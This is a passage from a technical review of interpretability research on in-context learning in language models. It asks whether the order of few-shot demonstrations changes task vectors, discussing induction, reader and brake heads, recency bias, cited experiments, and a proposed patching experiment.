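Zheng and colleagues call the hidden state at a demonstration's answer token, such as "Tokyo" or "0", a local task vector. The global task vector is the hidden state at the last "is", the position that Hendel and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues tested how much the model depends on the local vectors by overwriting them with zeros or random values. For capitals, accuracy held up until they had overwritten the vectors at every answer token. For strings, it fell gradually as they overwrote more of them. Evidently, one capital pair can give the model the information it would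 get from the others, while each string example adds more.

They also removed only the string-length information from the local vectors. This lowered accuracy when done in the early layers but had little effect from about layer 13. They conclude that the later vectors encode the rule more abstractly. Another possibility is that the last token has already collected the relevant information by then, so changing the answer tokens has little effect.

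To test which vectors transfer, the researchers copied the global vector into a prompt without demonstrations. They copied the local vectors into a prompt with the same number of other demonstrations, all with random labels. The table gives LLaMA-7B's accuracy at the best layer:

| Task | Few-shot prompt | Global vector from one prompt | Global vector, averaged | Local vectors from one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
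| Simple string longer than five | 79% | 49% | 63% | 66% |
| Random string longer than five | 80% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Digit of at least five | 69% | 63% | 57% | 65% |
| Country to capital | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% |
| Antonyms | 86% | 75% | 79% | 81% |

On the string task, accuracy with the global vector from one prompt stays near the 50% expected from guessing, while the local vectors recover about half of the accuracy that the demonstrations add. On the capitals task, one global vector works nearly as well as the few-shot prompt. One exception to this pattern is comparing two coordinates in Vicuna-7B, where an averaged global vector reached 80% accuracy and the few-shot prompt only 57%.

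The two interventions aren't equally difficult, either. Demonstrations with random labels still show that the answer has to be 0 or 1, but without demonstrations the model often gave some other token, which counted as wrong. Todd and colleagues' function vectors also worked much better with shuffled demonstrations than with none. Injecting the global vector into the random-label prompt would make the comparison fair.

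On capitals, the local vectors worked best at layers 6 to 10 and the global vector at layers 12 to 15. This fits the aggregation step that Bakalova and colleagues traced in word-mapping prompts. Zheng and colleagues found no such shift from local to global vectors on strings. They suggest that the local vectors converge in knowledge tasks but stay different in categorisation tasks, where a single vector therefore loses information.

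One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Replacing all local vectors in a prompt with their average cut accuracy on capitals from 80% to zero, while accuracy on simple strings stayed at 66%. If the capital vectors had converged, averaging them should have done less harm. The capital vectors may not yet be alike in the early layers, where patching them works best.

Shuffling the demonstrations barely changed these trends in a preliminary test. But the trends are averages over thousands of prompts, so they could stay the same even if order changed many individual answers.

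Classifying film reviews falls between the two kinds of task. The labels repeat, as they do with strings, but the model has already learned which words express approval. Evidence from real sentence classification is therefore more informative about film reviews.

### Retrieving the labels of similar demonstrations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied four text classification datasets, including SST-2, with GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They found that label words collect information from their demonstrations in the early layers, and that the last token retrieves this information from the label words in the later layers. Preventing the label words from attending to earlier text changed the output strongly when done in the first five layers, but hardly at all when done in the last five. In deep layers, the last token's attention to each label word predicted the model's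 answer well.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, extended this into a three-step account, tested on Llama 3 and Falcon models with six sentence classification datasets. In the film-review prompt, the steps are:

1. The colon before each label gathers a representation of its review, such as "Subpar acting". The final colon does the same for the query, "Amazing."
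2. Each label token copies the representation from the colon before it. The token "Negative" then represents both its own label and the review.
3. Attention heads at the final colon look for label tokens whose review resembles the query, and copy their labels.

The heads in step 3 are called induction heads. In their basic form, they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Here they match the content of two reviews instead of two identical tokens.

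To test the steps, Cho and colleagues cut the attention links that each one needs. Llama 3 8B scored 68.6% with four demonstrations and all links intact:

| Links cut in all layers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| From each demonstration's text to its colon | −30.6 points |
| From the query's text to the final colon | −28.4 points |
| From each colon to its label | −3.4 points |
| From the labels to the final colon | −10.2 points |
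| No links cut, but no demonstrations | −17.9 points |

Cutting the same number of random links lowered performance by at most 1.6 points. If the final colon received information about the demonstrations only through their labels, cutting its links to those labels should lower performance as much as removing the demonstrations. The drop was 7.7 points smaller, so the information must also reach the final colon by other routes. For example, the final colon can attend to earlier colons, which have already retrieved labels from the demonstrations before them. The 3.4-point loss for step 2 supports the claim that Cho and colleagues' circuit contributes, but not their stronger claim that it is dominant.

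They also explain recency-label bias. They gave the model the same review after different numbers of demonstrations and compared the hidden states at the review's colon. The states were more alike when the two positions were close together. A late demonstration therefore resembles the query partly because it is near the query, so its label should receive more attention. They attribute majority-label bias to induction heads, more than half of which attend to labels largely regardless of whether the labels fit the query. What these heads copy therefore reflects how often each label occurs.

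The encoding step could also make order matter. Without demonstrations, the model encoded reviews worse when it assigned their wording a low probability, but this relation disappeared after eight demonstrations. A review with unlikely wording may therefore be more useful late in the prompt, after easier ones. These explanations of order rest on similarities between hidden states, and Cho and colleagues didn't vary position to confirm them.

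### Separability and alignment

A model can encode the difference between positive and negative reviews without expressing it in its answers. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning*, divide classification into these two parts. For a direction u and n queries with hidden states hᵢ and labels A or B, separability is the share of queries that fall on the correct side:

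$$S(u)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i:y_i=A,\ u\cdot h_i\ge 0\}+\#\{i:y_i=B,\ u\cdot h_i<0\}\Big)$$

The model's accuracy can't exceed the highest S(u) over all directions. Accuracy reaches that limit only if the direction with the highest S(u) matches the one the model uses to choose between the two label words, a condition called alignment. The label words must also score higher than all other tokens.

Suppose positive reviews have the hidden state (3, −1) and negative reviews have (−3, −1). The first number separates the two groups perfectly. But if the model predicts "Positive" only when the second number is above zero, it labels every review negative and scores 50%. Calibration can't fix this, because both groups have the same label score.

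Yang and colleagues measured separability and alignment in seven models on six datasets, mostly with eight demonstrations. In Llama-2-70B, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, and alignment rose afterwards. Demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 points but hardly changed separability, so nearly all of their benefit came through alignment.

The researchers then disabled the 10% of heads that behaved most like induction heads. This sharply reduced alignment, and accuracy fell from 81% to 2.5%. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered accuracy only to 79%. Guessing among the labels at random would score far more than 2.5%, so the model must have stopped giving labels at all. The experiment shows that these heads are needed to produce label words, but it is weaker evidence of how they help select the right one.

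Adding the induction heads' output to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy substantially, so it works as a task vector for classification. It may work here, even though global vectors failed on strings, because these models already separate positive from negative reviews. A vector that makes the label words likely could then be enough, whereas on strings it would also have to encode the threshold.

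Order might affect separability or alignment. When Yang and colleagues changed the number of demonstrations, the way they chose them, and the label words, the differences in accuracy corresponded mainly to differences in alignment. They didn't compare orders. If order acts in the same way, a bad order could leave the reviews perfectly distinguishable in the hidden states but not in the label scores.

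A result from Cho and colleagues suggests that demonstration order could impair a model's answers without damaging its encoding of the inputs. Llama 3 70B answered correctly 66.2% of the time, while a simple classifier built from its final-layer hidden states for 256 labelled inputs reached 83.2%. Training a separate classifier for each order of the same demonstrations would show whether a bad order damages the encoding or only the model's answers.

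### Reader heads

The most detailed account of label retrieval is a preprint, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). It covers three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and mostly uses invented labels, which have no set meaning until the demonstrations give them one. A demonstration might be a complaint about a restaurant followed by "-> bar", or a compliment followed by "-> foo".

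Effects are measured on the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. This is the log-odds of the right label, in nats. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. If the right label has a probability of 80%, the margin is 1.39 nats, and losing one nat lowers the probability to about 60%.

In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers first write the class of each sentence into the hidden state of the label that follows it. The hidden state at "bar" now represents both "complaint" and "bar". About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels whose classes match. This resembles steps 2 and 3 of the account by Cho and colleagues, but each label stores a class rather than a whole review.

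Gao and Gao replaced one sentence in a six-shot prompt with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats on average. When they ran the original prompt and inserted only the altered key vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29, the margin fell by 2.35 nats. Replacing a sentence with a different one of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The margin therefore depends on the sentence's class, and this effect comes mostly through the keys at the label tokens.

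No single reader head is essential. Disabling twenty of them together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02.

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so a reader with nothing to copy has to put its attention somewhere. In these models, it goes mostly to the first token of the prompt. If n of N labels match the query, and a matching label gets e^L times the attention of a non-matching one, the share that goes to matching labels is

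$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r}$$

where r stands for the first token and everything else. With six matching labels out of twelve, e^L = 2.72 and r = 10, the share is about 50%. If r rises to 200, it falls to 7%.

A signal at the last token seems to lower r when any label in the prompt has occurred twice. One reader in Qwen3-4B put 91% of its attention on the first token when four demonstrations had four different labels, but 21% when two labels occurred twice each. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% with six.

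In a word-mapping prompt such as country-to-capital, every answer is different, so the readers should mostly stay inactive and the model would need another mechanism. Gao and Gao didn't test such prompts, and the effect doesn't hold in every model. With four different labels, Llama-3.2-3B still gave one of them as its answer in 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that label words guided the answer in prompts with one demonstration per class, though those labels were meaningful words.

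Retrieval could also explain why a global task vector fails when the prompt defines the rule. If the dummy query is a complaint, the last token first represents "complaint" and later "bar". It may never hold the full mapping, in which compliments are "foo" and complaints are "bar". That mapping stays spread over the demonstrations' label tokens, which are missing from a prompt without demonstrations.

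### Brake heads and the last label

Gao and Gao shuffled the demonstrations in twelve-shot prompts. The mean margin stayed the same, but on half of the prompts the margin moved by more than a nat. Qwen3-4B's mean margin on such prompts was 0.68 nats, which gives the right label a probability of 66%. Reducing that margin by one nat lowers the probability to 42%, so a shift of this size can easily change the answer.

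An unchanged mean margin is weak evidence that demonstration order doesn't affect a model's predictions. In the label-pull model, the mean margin is 1 under both PPNN and PNNP, but accuracy is 50% under PPNN and 100% under PNNP. A pull towards the last label raises the margin for queries with that label as much as it lowers the margin for the rest, so it cancels out in the average.

A more sensitive test plots the margin against the position of the last demonstration with the right label. Gao and Gao used it to compare the intact model with a version that had 24 heads disabled. They call these heads brakes because they lower the score of the most recent label. The model with the heads disabled was biased toward whichever label came last, while the intact model was close to neutral at twelve demonstrations.

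They attribute the recency bias itself to the readers, whose attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. The last label therefore gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally well-matched first label. In word-mapping prompts, contextualisation largely evened out this kind of preference. In classification prompts it persists, and a separate group of heads offsets its effect on the answer.

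With six demonstrations, the attention heads that push against the latest label outweighed those that push toward it, so the model was biased against that label. This matches the "anti-recency" effect that Tan and colleagues observed in newer models with short prompts. Two opposing groups of heads would explain why recency bias can reverse with prompt length, and perhaps also between GPT-3 and newer models.

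Disabling the brakes raised the mean margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. If the brakes only corrected for recency by suppressing the last label, and that label were correct half the time, disabling them would hardly change the mean margin. They must therefore also suppress the correct label when the readers copy it.

In SmolLM3-3B, three attention heads account for most of the effect of demonstration order. Llama-3.2-3B also has a group of heads that lower its margin. Disabling them raised the margin by 1.90 nats, but Gao and Gao do not report a corresponding result on demonstration order for this model.

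Training on long prompts was expected to strengthen the brakes, since a recency bias lowers accuracy on such prompts. To test this, Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned for 400 steps, once on prompts with many demonstrations and once on prompts with few. Disabling the brakes then raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the many-demonstration version and 1.44 nats in the other, about the same as before training. In both versions, disabling the readers lowered the margin by about three times as much as before. It is therefore unknown what sets the strength of the brakes during a model's original training.

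### From label pulls to label retrieval

Zhao and colleagues described recency-label bias as a pull towards the last label that is the same for every query. Retrieval implies something more complicated, because the readers' attention depends on how well a demonstration matches the query as well as on its position. Wang, Li and colleagues suggested treating the attention to each label as an approximation of that label's probability. Under that simplification, the log-odds of "Positive" for a query x are

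$$\ell(x)=\ln\frac{\sum_{i\in P} b_i\,m_i(x)}{\sum_{i\in N} b_i\,m_i(x)}$$

Here P and N are the positive and negative demonstrations, mᵢ(x) measures how well demonstration i matches the query, and bᵢ is a factor for its position. With one demonstration per label, position adds the constant ln(b_P/b_N) to every score, and calibration can remove this shift.

With more demonstrations, the position factors can also change how far apart the two kinds of review are. In an invented example, the prompt has the label pattern PNNP and the position factors 1, 1.25, 1.6 and 2. Each label has one clear review, with a match of 8 to queries of its own class and 1 to others, and one vague review, with a match of 1 to every query. The clear negative review is in second place. The table shows what happens when the two positive reviews trade places:

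| Position of the clear positive review | Score of a positive query | Score of a negative query | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.79 | −1.35 | 3.14 |
| First | 1.26 | −1.35 | 2.61 |

For a positive query, the clear review in last place contributes 8 × 2 and the vague one in first place contributes 1, so the score is ln(17/2.85) ≈ 1.79. Swapping the two reviews lowers the score to ln(10/2.85) ≈ 1.26. The negative query's score doesn't change, so the two queries are less separated, and moving the threshold can't restore the lost separation. The label-pull model predicts no difference between the two orders because they have the same label pattern. A preference for late labels can therefore reduce discrimination as well as shift the scores, which might explain some of the variance that remains after calibration.

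Any one demonstration should be less able to do this in a longer prompt. In Qwen3-4B, 18% of one reader's attention went to the matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine, so each label's share fell by about a third. This fits Bertsch and colleagues' finding that shuffling changes fewer predictions in very long prompts. It also means that the formula for the readers' attention doesn't extend to longer prompts. When its constants were fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations and it was applied to prompts with eighteen, it overestimated the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of the heads.

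The evidence that reader and brake heads exist is fairly strong for a single preprint. Gao and Gao compared their interventions with random heads, confirmed the selected heads on new prompts, and found both groups in all three models. The evidence that these heads explain order effects is weaker. A recency bias appeared when they disabled the brake heads, but they didn't test whether removing the reader heads' preference for late labels would eliminate the order effect. Their table of effects gives confidence intervals for the main knockouts but none for the order measurements.

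The account also leaves much of the order effect unexplained. If readers and brakes nearly cancel at twelve demonstrations, an average pull towards the last label can't explain why half of the prompts still move by more than a nat. The two groups may balance only on average, with too much braking on some prompts and too little on others. Changes in how the model encodes each demonstration could also contribute. Measuring each group's contribution for each shuffled prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

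Invented labels probably make answers easier to change than they are in practice. When Gao and Gao used words that described the classes, such as "animal" and "food", Qwen3-4B's mean margin rose to 5.4 nats, and about half of that margin came from the words' meaning rather than the demonstrations. Losing one nat from it lowers the probability of the right label only from 99.5% to 98.8%. Meaningful labels may therefore be one reason order now changes accuracy by only a point or two on many standard datasets.

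## Whether the task vector depends on demonstration order

Two findings about accuracy suggest, but don't prove, that demonstration order changes the task vector. Reordering the demonstrations changes accuracy by about 2 points on average in the models that Li and colleagues tested. Accuracy also depends on the task vector, since injecting one makes a model do a task that it otherwise mostly fails. But order could affect accuracy without changing the task vector.

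A few-shot prompt affects the model's answer in several ways, so demonstration order could change the answer without changing the task vector. It could bias the model toward the last demonstration's label, or change how the last token attends to the query and the demonstrations in later layers. An effect of order on the answer therefore doesn't show that the task vector depends on order.

Some prompts have a large effect that their vectors don't reproduce. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether GPT-J and Qwen3-4B could identify the words a negation applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", those words are "call customer service often". The test included only sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so few-shot accuracy was 100% by construction. Injecting function vectors or task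 vectors gave between 0% and 50% accuracy. On the easier task of picking out the negation word itself, the best vectors reached 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. The failure may be partly because answers of several words are harder to produce from one vector, but the vectors had little effect in GPT-J even when the answer was a single word.

A fixed vector also leaves out any effect of the demonstrations that differs between queries. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares each query's hidden state with and without 30 demonstrations and tries to predict the difference. A constant vector couldn't capture how this difference varied from query to query, so the method needs a mapping that takes the query's state as input. If reordering the demonstrations mainly changes this query-dependent part, a vector extracted with one dummy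 query may miss the change.

### Three hypotheses

For film reviews, the vector from a prompt with its demonstrations in order π can be split into two parts:

$$v(\pi)=c(\pi)+b(\pi)\,u$$

Here u is a unit vector that pushes the model towards "Positive" and away from "Negative", and b is the size of that push. The rest of the vector, c, includes the task content, meaning whatever makes the model judge sentiment and answer with a label.

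Under the content hypothesis, order changes c, so a bad order produces a vector that makes the model worse at judging sentiment or makes it do some other task. Under the leaning hypothesis, order changes only b, so the vector still conveys the task but favours one label. Under the bypass hypothesis, order changes neither, and the harm from a bad order arises outside the vector.

The three make different predictions for injection accuracy. Suppose a good order gives 90% accuracy as an ordinary prompt and a bad order gives 60%. With invented numbers, the pure cases would look like this:

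| Hypothesis | Vector from the good order | Vector from the bad order | Bad order's vector with its leaning corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Leaning | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| Bypass | 80% | 80% | 80% |

More than one of these hypotheses could be true at once, and their relative importance may differ between kinds of prompt. A country-to-capital prompt has no short list of labels to lean towards, so the leaning hypothesis hardly applies to it. That hypothesis is the obvious candidate for film reviews, because much of the order effect in GPT-3 came from recent labels.

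One of Liu's results looks like what the leaning hypothesis predicts, although the experiment changed the labels in the prompt, not their order. In Pythia-1B, a prompt with skewed labels gave "dog" a probability of about 5% for descriptions of dogs. Copying in activations from a balanced prompt at three of the model's 16 layers raised the probability to 43%, close to the balanced prompt's 44%. With either prompt, the right answer was readable in the middle layers nearly 100% of the time, so the skewed labels apparently overrode an answer that was already there.

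Which hypothesis looks right can also depend on the layer the task vector is taken from. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, Gao and Gao found that reader heads, which read the demonstrations' labels, act from about layer 21, and brake heads, which push against the latest label, act in layers 22 to 34. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of the information about the query's class. A task vector from the middle of the network, around layer 18, would be too early to contain the output of any of these heads. If reader and brake heads cause the order effect, the vector at layer 18 would be the same for every order, as the bypass hypothesis predicts. A vector from layer 30 would contain what the reader heads had copied, including any preference for late labels.

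### A patching test under all 24 orders

The most direct test so far is in an appendix to *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025). Kim distinguishes the task schema, which is the kind of task (such as "names go with sports"), from the binding, which is the particular pairs (such as Tim with basketball).

To test for the schema, Kim runs one few-shot prompt and stores the last-token output of the small network in a late layer (the part that transforms each token's state separately). Kim then patches this output into a second few-shot prompt, replacing the corresponding output there, and measures the total probability that the model gives to a list of words from a category, such as 50 food words including "pizza" and "sushi". Across eight models, patches from a prompt for the same category kept 113.8% of the demonstrations' effect on average, and patches from another category kept 0.9%. A figure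 above 100% means that the patch strengthened the effect.

Kim repeated the test in Llama-2-7B with all 24 orders of four name-to-sport demonstrations:

| Measure | Mean ± standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right category | 98.4% ± 1.8 | 90.7% to 99.4% |
| Selectivity | 96.7% ± 1.9 | 89.7% to 98.4% |

Selectivity here seems to be the category's probability after a patch from the same category minus its probability after a patch from another category. The effect of position was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), and Kim concludes that the encoding of the task schema is robust to order.

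That looks right for most orders, but the lowest value, 90.7%, is 4.3 standard deviations below the mean, and that one order accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance among the 24. The test for position uses ranks, so it doesn't reflect how far that order falls below the others. It also compares groups of orders, which makes it poor at detecting a single outlier. Measuring that order again with other names would show whether it's a real exception or noise.

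Differences also look smaller when percentages are close to 100. In log-odds, 90.7% is 2.3 and 99.4% is 5.1, so the best and worst orders are 2.8 apart, although their probabilities differ by less than nine percentage points. The same drop in log-odds from a starting probability of 80% would leave about 19%.

The task also makes invariance likely. All four demonstrations show a name followed by a sport, so each provides about the same evidence. Swapping two demonstrations with equal sub-vectors doesn't change their weighted sum. In a similar person-to-sport task, Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B needed only the types of the inputs and outputs. A prompt that mixes "put → put" with "sing → sang" would be a much harder test of invariance.

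Kim's measure also differs from injection accuracy because it counts any sport as a success, so an order that made the model answer "tennis" instead of "basketball" would score the same. The patched output comes from layers at 75% to 92% of the network's depth, where the model may already be preparing to name a sport, whereas Hendel and colleagues' task vectors worked best in the middle layers. Kim also doesn't specify whether the 24 orders apply to the prompt that supplies the patch or the one that receives it. If only the receiving prompt changed, the patch was the same every time, and its stability is weak evidence of how order affects the vector.

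In the same paper, Kim reports that recent demonstrations tend to have less effect on tasks the model already knows well, with a correlation of −0.494 and p = 0.033 over eight types of task. This is weak evidence, because a correlation of that size over eight data points would have a p-value of about 0.21, and 0.033 would take about 19 points. If the pattern is real, arbitrary tasks such as letters to numbers would be more likely to show an order effect than names and sports.

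Order could also affect binding. In OPT-1.3B, 8 of the 11 binding failures gave the answer from the wrong demonstration. Kim calls this recency bias but counts answers from any wrong demonstration, not only the last, so the 8 cases don't show that recency caused the errors. If order affects which demonstration the model copies, it could change the answer without changing the category, which would fit the bypass hypothesis.

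### Moving a wrong demonstration

The best evidence that position can affect the task vector comes from prompts with a mistake in them. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, studied letter tasks, such as giving the next letter, and list tasks, such as giving the last item. They took 100 prompts per task, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter model called Deepseek-coder, and measured how tightly the last token's hidden states cluster by task. For two tasks t and t′, with average states μ, the measure is

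$$\frac{\operatorname{var}_t+\operatorname{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert\mu_t-\mu_{t'}\rVert^2}$$

where var is the average squared distance of a task's vectors from their mean. They add this up over all pairs of tasks. A low value means that vectors for the same task are close together and far from those of other tasks. The layer with the lowest value was also the layer at which injected task vectors worked best.

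Jiang and colleagues then made one demonstration wrong and varied its position. The clusters blurred more and accuracy fell further when the wrong demonstration came later. They also computed the measure at the arrow of every demonstration. The blurring was worst at the demonstration right after the wrong one and faded as more correct demonstrations followed.

Moving a wrong pair from the start of the prompt to the end changes the order, so order evidently can affect the vector in these letter and list tasks when the demonstrations disagree. This supports the content hypothesis for such prompts, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the spread of the vectors and the accuracy of the full prompts, but didn't inject vectors from prompts with early and late mistakes to compare them.

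For prompts without mistakes, their results set only an upper bound on the effect of order, like the variance among vectors in Gemma 3. If the dummy query is the same in every prompt, the variance of the vectors for a task splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\operatorname{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[v\mid S]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S\big[\operatorname{Var}_\pi(v\mid S)\big]$$

The first part comes from the choice of the demonstration set S and the second from its order π. Jiang and colleagues found that the total is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so going from 4 to 16 cuts it to about a quarter, but they didn't measure the two parts separately.

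They also injected both single vectors and averages of vectors from many prompts. The averages did consistently better, so single vectors' deviations from the average must lower accuracy somewhat. But averaging cancels the effects of demonstration selection, order and query together. Extracting vectors from several orders of each demonstration set would separate the effect of order from the other two.

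### Hidden states that reflect order

A different task vector for each demonstration order wouldn't be enough to support the content hypothesis. Tao (2026) found in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* that models can represent orders differently and still answer correctly.

Tao shuffled the rules within a problem, not demonstrations. A problem might list F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4 and ask for G(F(3)). The answer is −2 in whatever order the rules appear. Tao tested 16 instruction-tuned models on 100 problems, each in the same 50 orders. The models had about 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Nvidia families.

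To measure how distinctly a model represents the orders, Tao averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer. With h for this average in problem t under order p, μₚ for the mean over the T problems in that order, and μ for the mean over all P orders, the permutation signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\lVert\mu_p-\mu\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{PT}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\lVert h_{t,p}-\mu_p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

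The numerator is the variation between orders, and the denominator is the variation between problems in the same order, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. Suppose the states are single numbers, and two problems have the values 1 and 3 in one order and 5 and 7 in another. The means for the two orders are 2 and 6, and the overall mean is 4. The variation between orders is 4 and the variation within each order is 1, so the ratio is 4.

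Tao averages the ratio over all layers and compares it with accuracy across the 16 models. One might expect accurate models to ignore an irrelevant order, but the ranking went the other way:

| Setting | Rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two steps, four distracting chains | 0.86 |
| Two steps, seven distracting chains | 0.73 |
| Three steps, four distracting chains | 0.62 |

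After controlling for model size, the correlation remained significant in both two-step settings. In the three-step setting it fell to 0.47, with p = 0.078.

The ratio can also be high because a model distinguishes less between the problems. If the values in the example were 0 and 4 in one order and 4 and 8 in the other, the means would still be 2 and 6, but the ratio would fall to 1. So the correlation might partly reflect how the better models encode numbers. Tao warns that the ratio may reflect superficial information about position and that a correlation doesn't show that encoding order helps.

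The accurate models solved the problems even though their hidden states differed between orders. Task vectors could also differ between orders without affecting accuracy. For example, two film-review vectors could point in clearly different directions because one records that the prompt ended with a negative review, yet the model could judge sentiment equally well with either.

The ratio would need two changes before it could measure task vectors. First, it would have to use the last token's state instead of an average over every token, because the average also includes the states of all the rules, which change with position under a causal mask. Second, "the same order" would need a definition that applies across different sets of reviews, and a label pattern such as PPNN would provide one.

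*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) compares the hidden state of one token in a demonstration as that demonstration moves through the prompt. The states were less similar across positions in Llama-2-chat-7B than in Flan-T5-XL, whose encoder lets every token attend to the whole prompt. But the Llama states came from the last layer, and no later layer attends to them, so they can't affect the answer to the query. Comparing states in the early and middle layers would reveal more about the task vector, because those are the layers where the prompt's last token collects information from the demonstrations.

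### Format as a comparison

The effect of order can be compared with the effect of format, which also shouldn't change the task. Opiełka and colleagues computed per-prompt function vectors for seven word relations, such as antonyms and plurals. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

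In Llama-3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, or an angle of about 26 degrees, even though the prompts had different demonstrations and queries. The average also seems to include pairs of prompts for different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. Reordering the demonstrations therefore probably turns a function vector far less than changing the format does.

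An order effect of 26 degrees or less could still matter. If the average includes different relations, an antonym vector and a plural vector can be that close together and still make the model do different things.

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects as well as their angles. They averaged vectors over prompts of each format and injected them into prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English-to-French pairs. Without an injected vector, the model responded to the query "salty" by giving the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. An antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. One from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with a bracket. A function vector can therefore include a surface feature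 of the prompt it came from. If the leaning hypothesis is right, it would similarly include a preference for the last label.

Demonstration order may affect which task the model performs. When the prompt gave three antonym pairs followed by two French translation pairs, the model translated. But the translation pairs always came last, so the model may be more likely to translate regardless of order. Testing prompts with the antonym pairs last would have distinguished these explanations.

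The researchers also looked for attention heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. In all four models, none of the five best was among the five heads that contributed most to the function vector. Vectors built from the format-independent heads were more stable across formats but had very little effect in prompts without demonstrations. One could probably also find heads whose output doesn't depend on demonstration order, but we could infer little about the model's answers from their stability unless injecting their output made the model do the task.

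### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment on film reviews would extract a separate vector for every order and inject each one:

1. Take two positive and two negative reviews and arrange them in all 24 orders. Every order then has the same balanced labels.
2. After each order, add the same few dummy queries, half of them positive. Store the last token's hidden state at several layers, and compute the per-prompt function vector. Average over the dummy queries but not over the orders.
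3. Inject each vector into prompts that contain only a new review. Measure accuracy and log-odds on several hundred reviews, and measure the accuracy of the full four-shot prompt in that order on the same reviews.
4. Give all 24 vectors the same label leaning and inject them again.

For the last step, with b̄ for the average leaning over the orders, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde v(\pi)=v(\pi)-\big(u\cdot v(\pi)-\bar b\big)\,u$$

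Setting the leaning to its average is safer than setting it to zero, because answering with a label may require some of that component. The direction u should come from other sets of reviews, for example as the difference between prompts with mostly positive and mostly negative labels. Estimating it by comparing the orders that end in P with those that end in N would be circular, because removing that direction would make the two groups equal on average even if they also differed in task content.

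The dummy queries must be balanced because a late-layer vector may already contain the answer to its dummy query. With only negative dummy queries, every vector could push the model towards "Negative", and a bad order might look good only because it pushes the model towards "Positive".

If accuracy with the injected vectors tracks accuracy with the full prompts both before and after step 4, order changes the content of the vector. If it does so only before step 4, order changes the leaning. If accuracy differs between the full prompts but not between the injected vectors, order affects accuracy through something other than the vector.

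That last outcome would be informative only if the vectors work, because 24 vectors that all fail would also have equal accuracies. Zheng and colleagues' global vectors stayed near chance accuracy on their string task. Sentiment should be an easier case, because the models already separate positive from negative reviews. The log-odds would also show differences that are too small to change an answer.

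One set of reviews wouldn't be enough, because with 500 test reviews, noise of about 1 point would be half the size of a typical order effect. Twenty sets would give 480 vectors instead of 24 and reduce the standard error of a rank correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.05.

The same procedure would work for past-tense prompts with ambiguous verbs, without step 4, since they have no fixed labels. These prompts are the most likely to support the content hypothesis. If putting "sing → sang" first gives a vector for copying and putting it last gives one for past tense, injecting the vectors should show the difference clearly. Only vectors from the end of the prompt are relevant to this test, because the intermediate vectors differ between orders anyway.

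A complementary test would leave the demonstrations in place and patch the hidden state from a run with a good order into a run with a bad one. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for prompts that put the image either before or after the question. In InternVL2-8B, patching from the image-first run into the question-first run recovered little before layer 17 and much more from about layers 18 to 20, after which the effect levelled off. Qwen3-VL showed a similar pattern.

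If recovery with reordered demonstrations begins at the layers where task vectors work best, that would suggest that the vector carries the order effect, whereas recovery that begins only where the reader heads act would suggest that the effect bypasses the vector. Success in the last few layers would be uninformative, because the last token's state there practically determines the answer.

In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class and copied the outputs of twenty reader heads from the changed prompt into the original. When the labels were rare words, this reproduced 1.08 nats of the 1.80-nat difference between the two prompts. Copying these outputs between two orderings of the same demonstrations would measure how much of the order effect passes through these heads, but they didn't try it.

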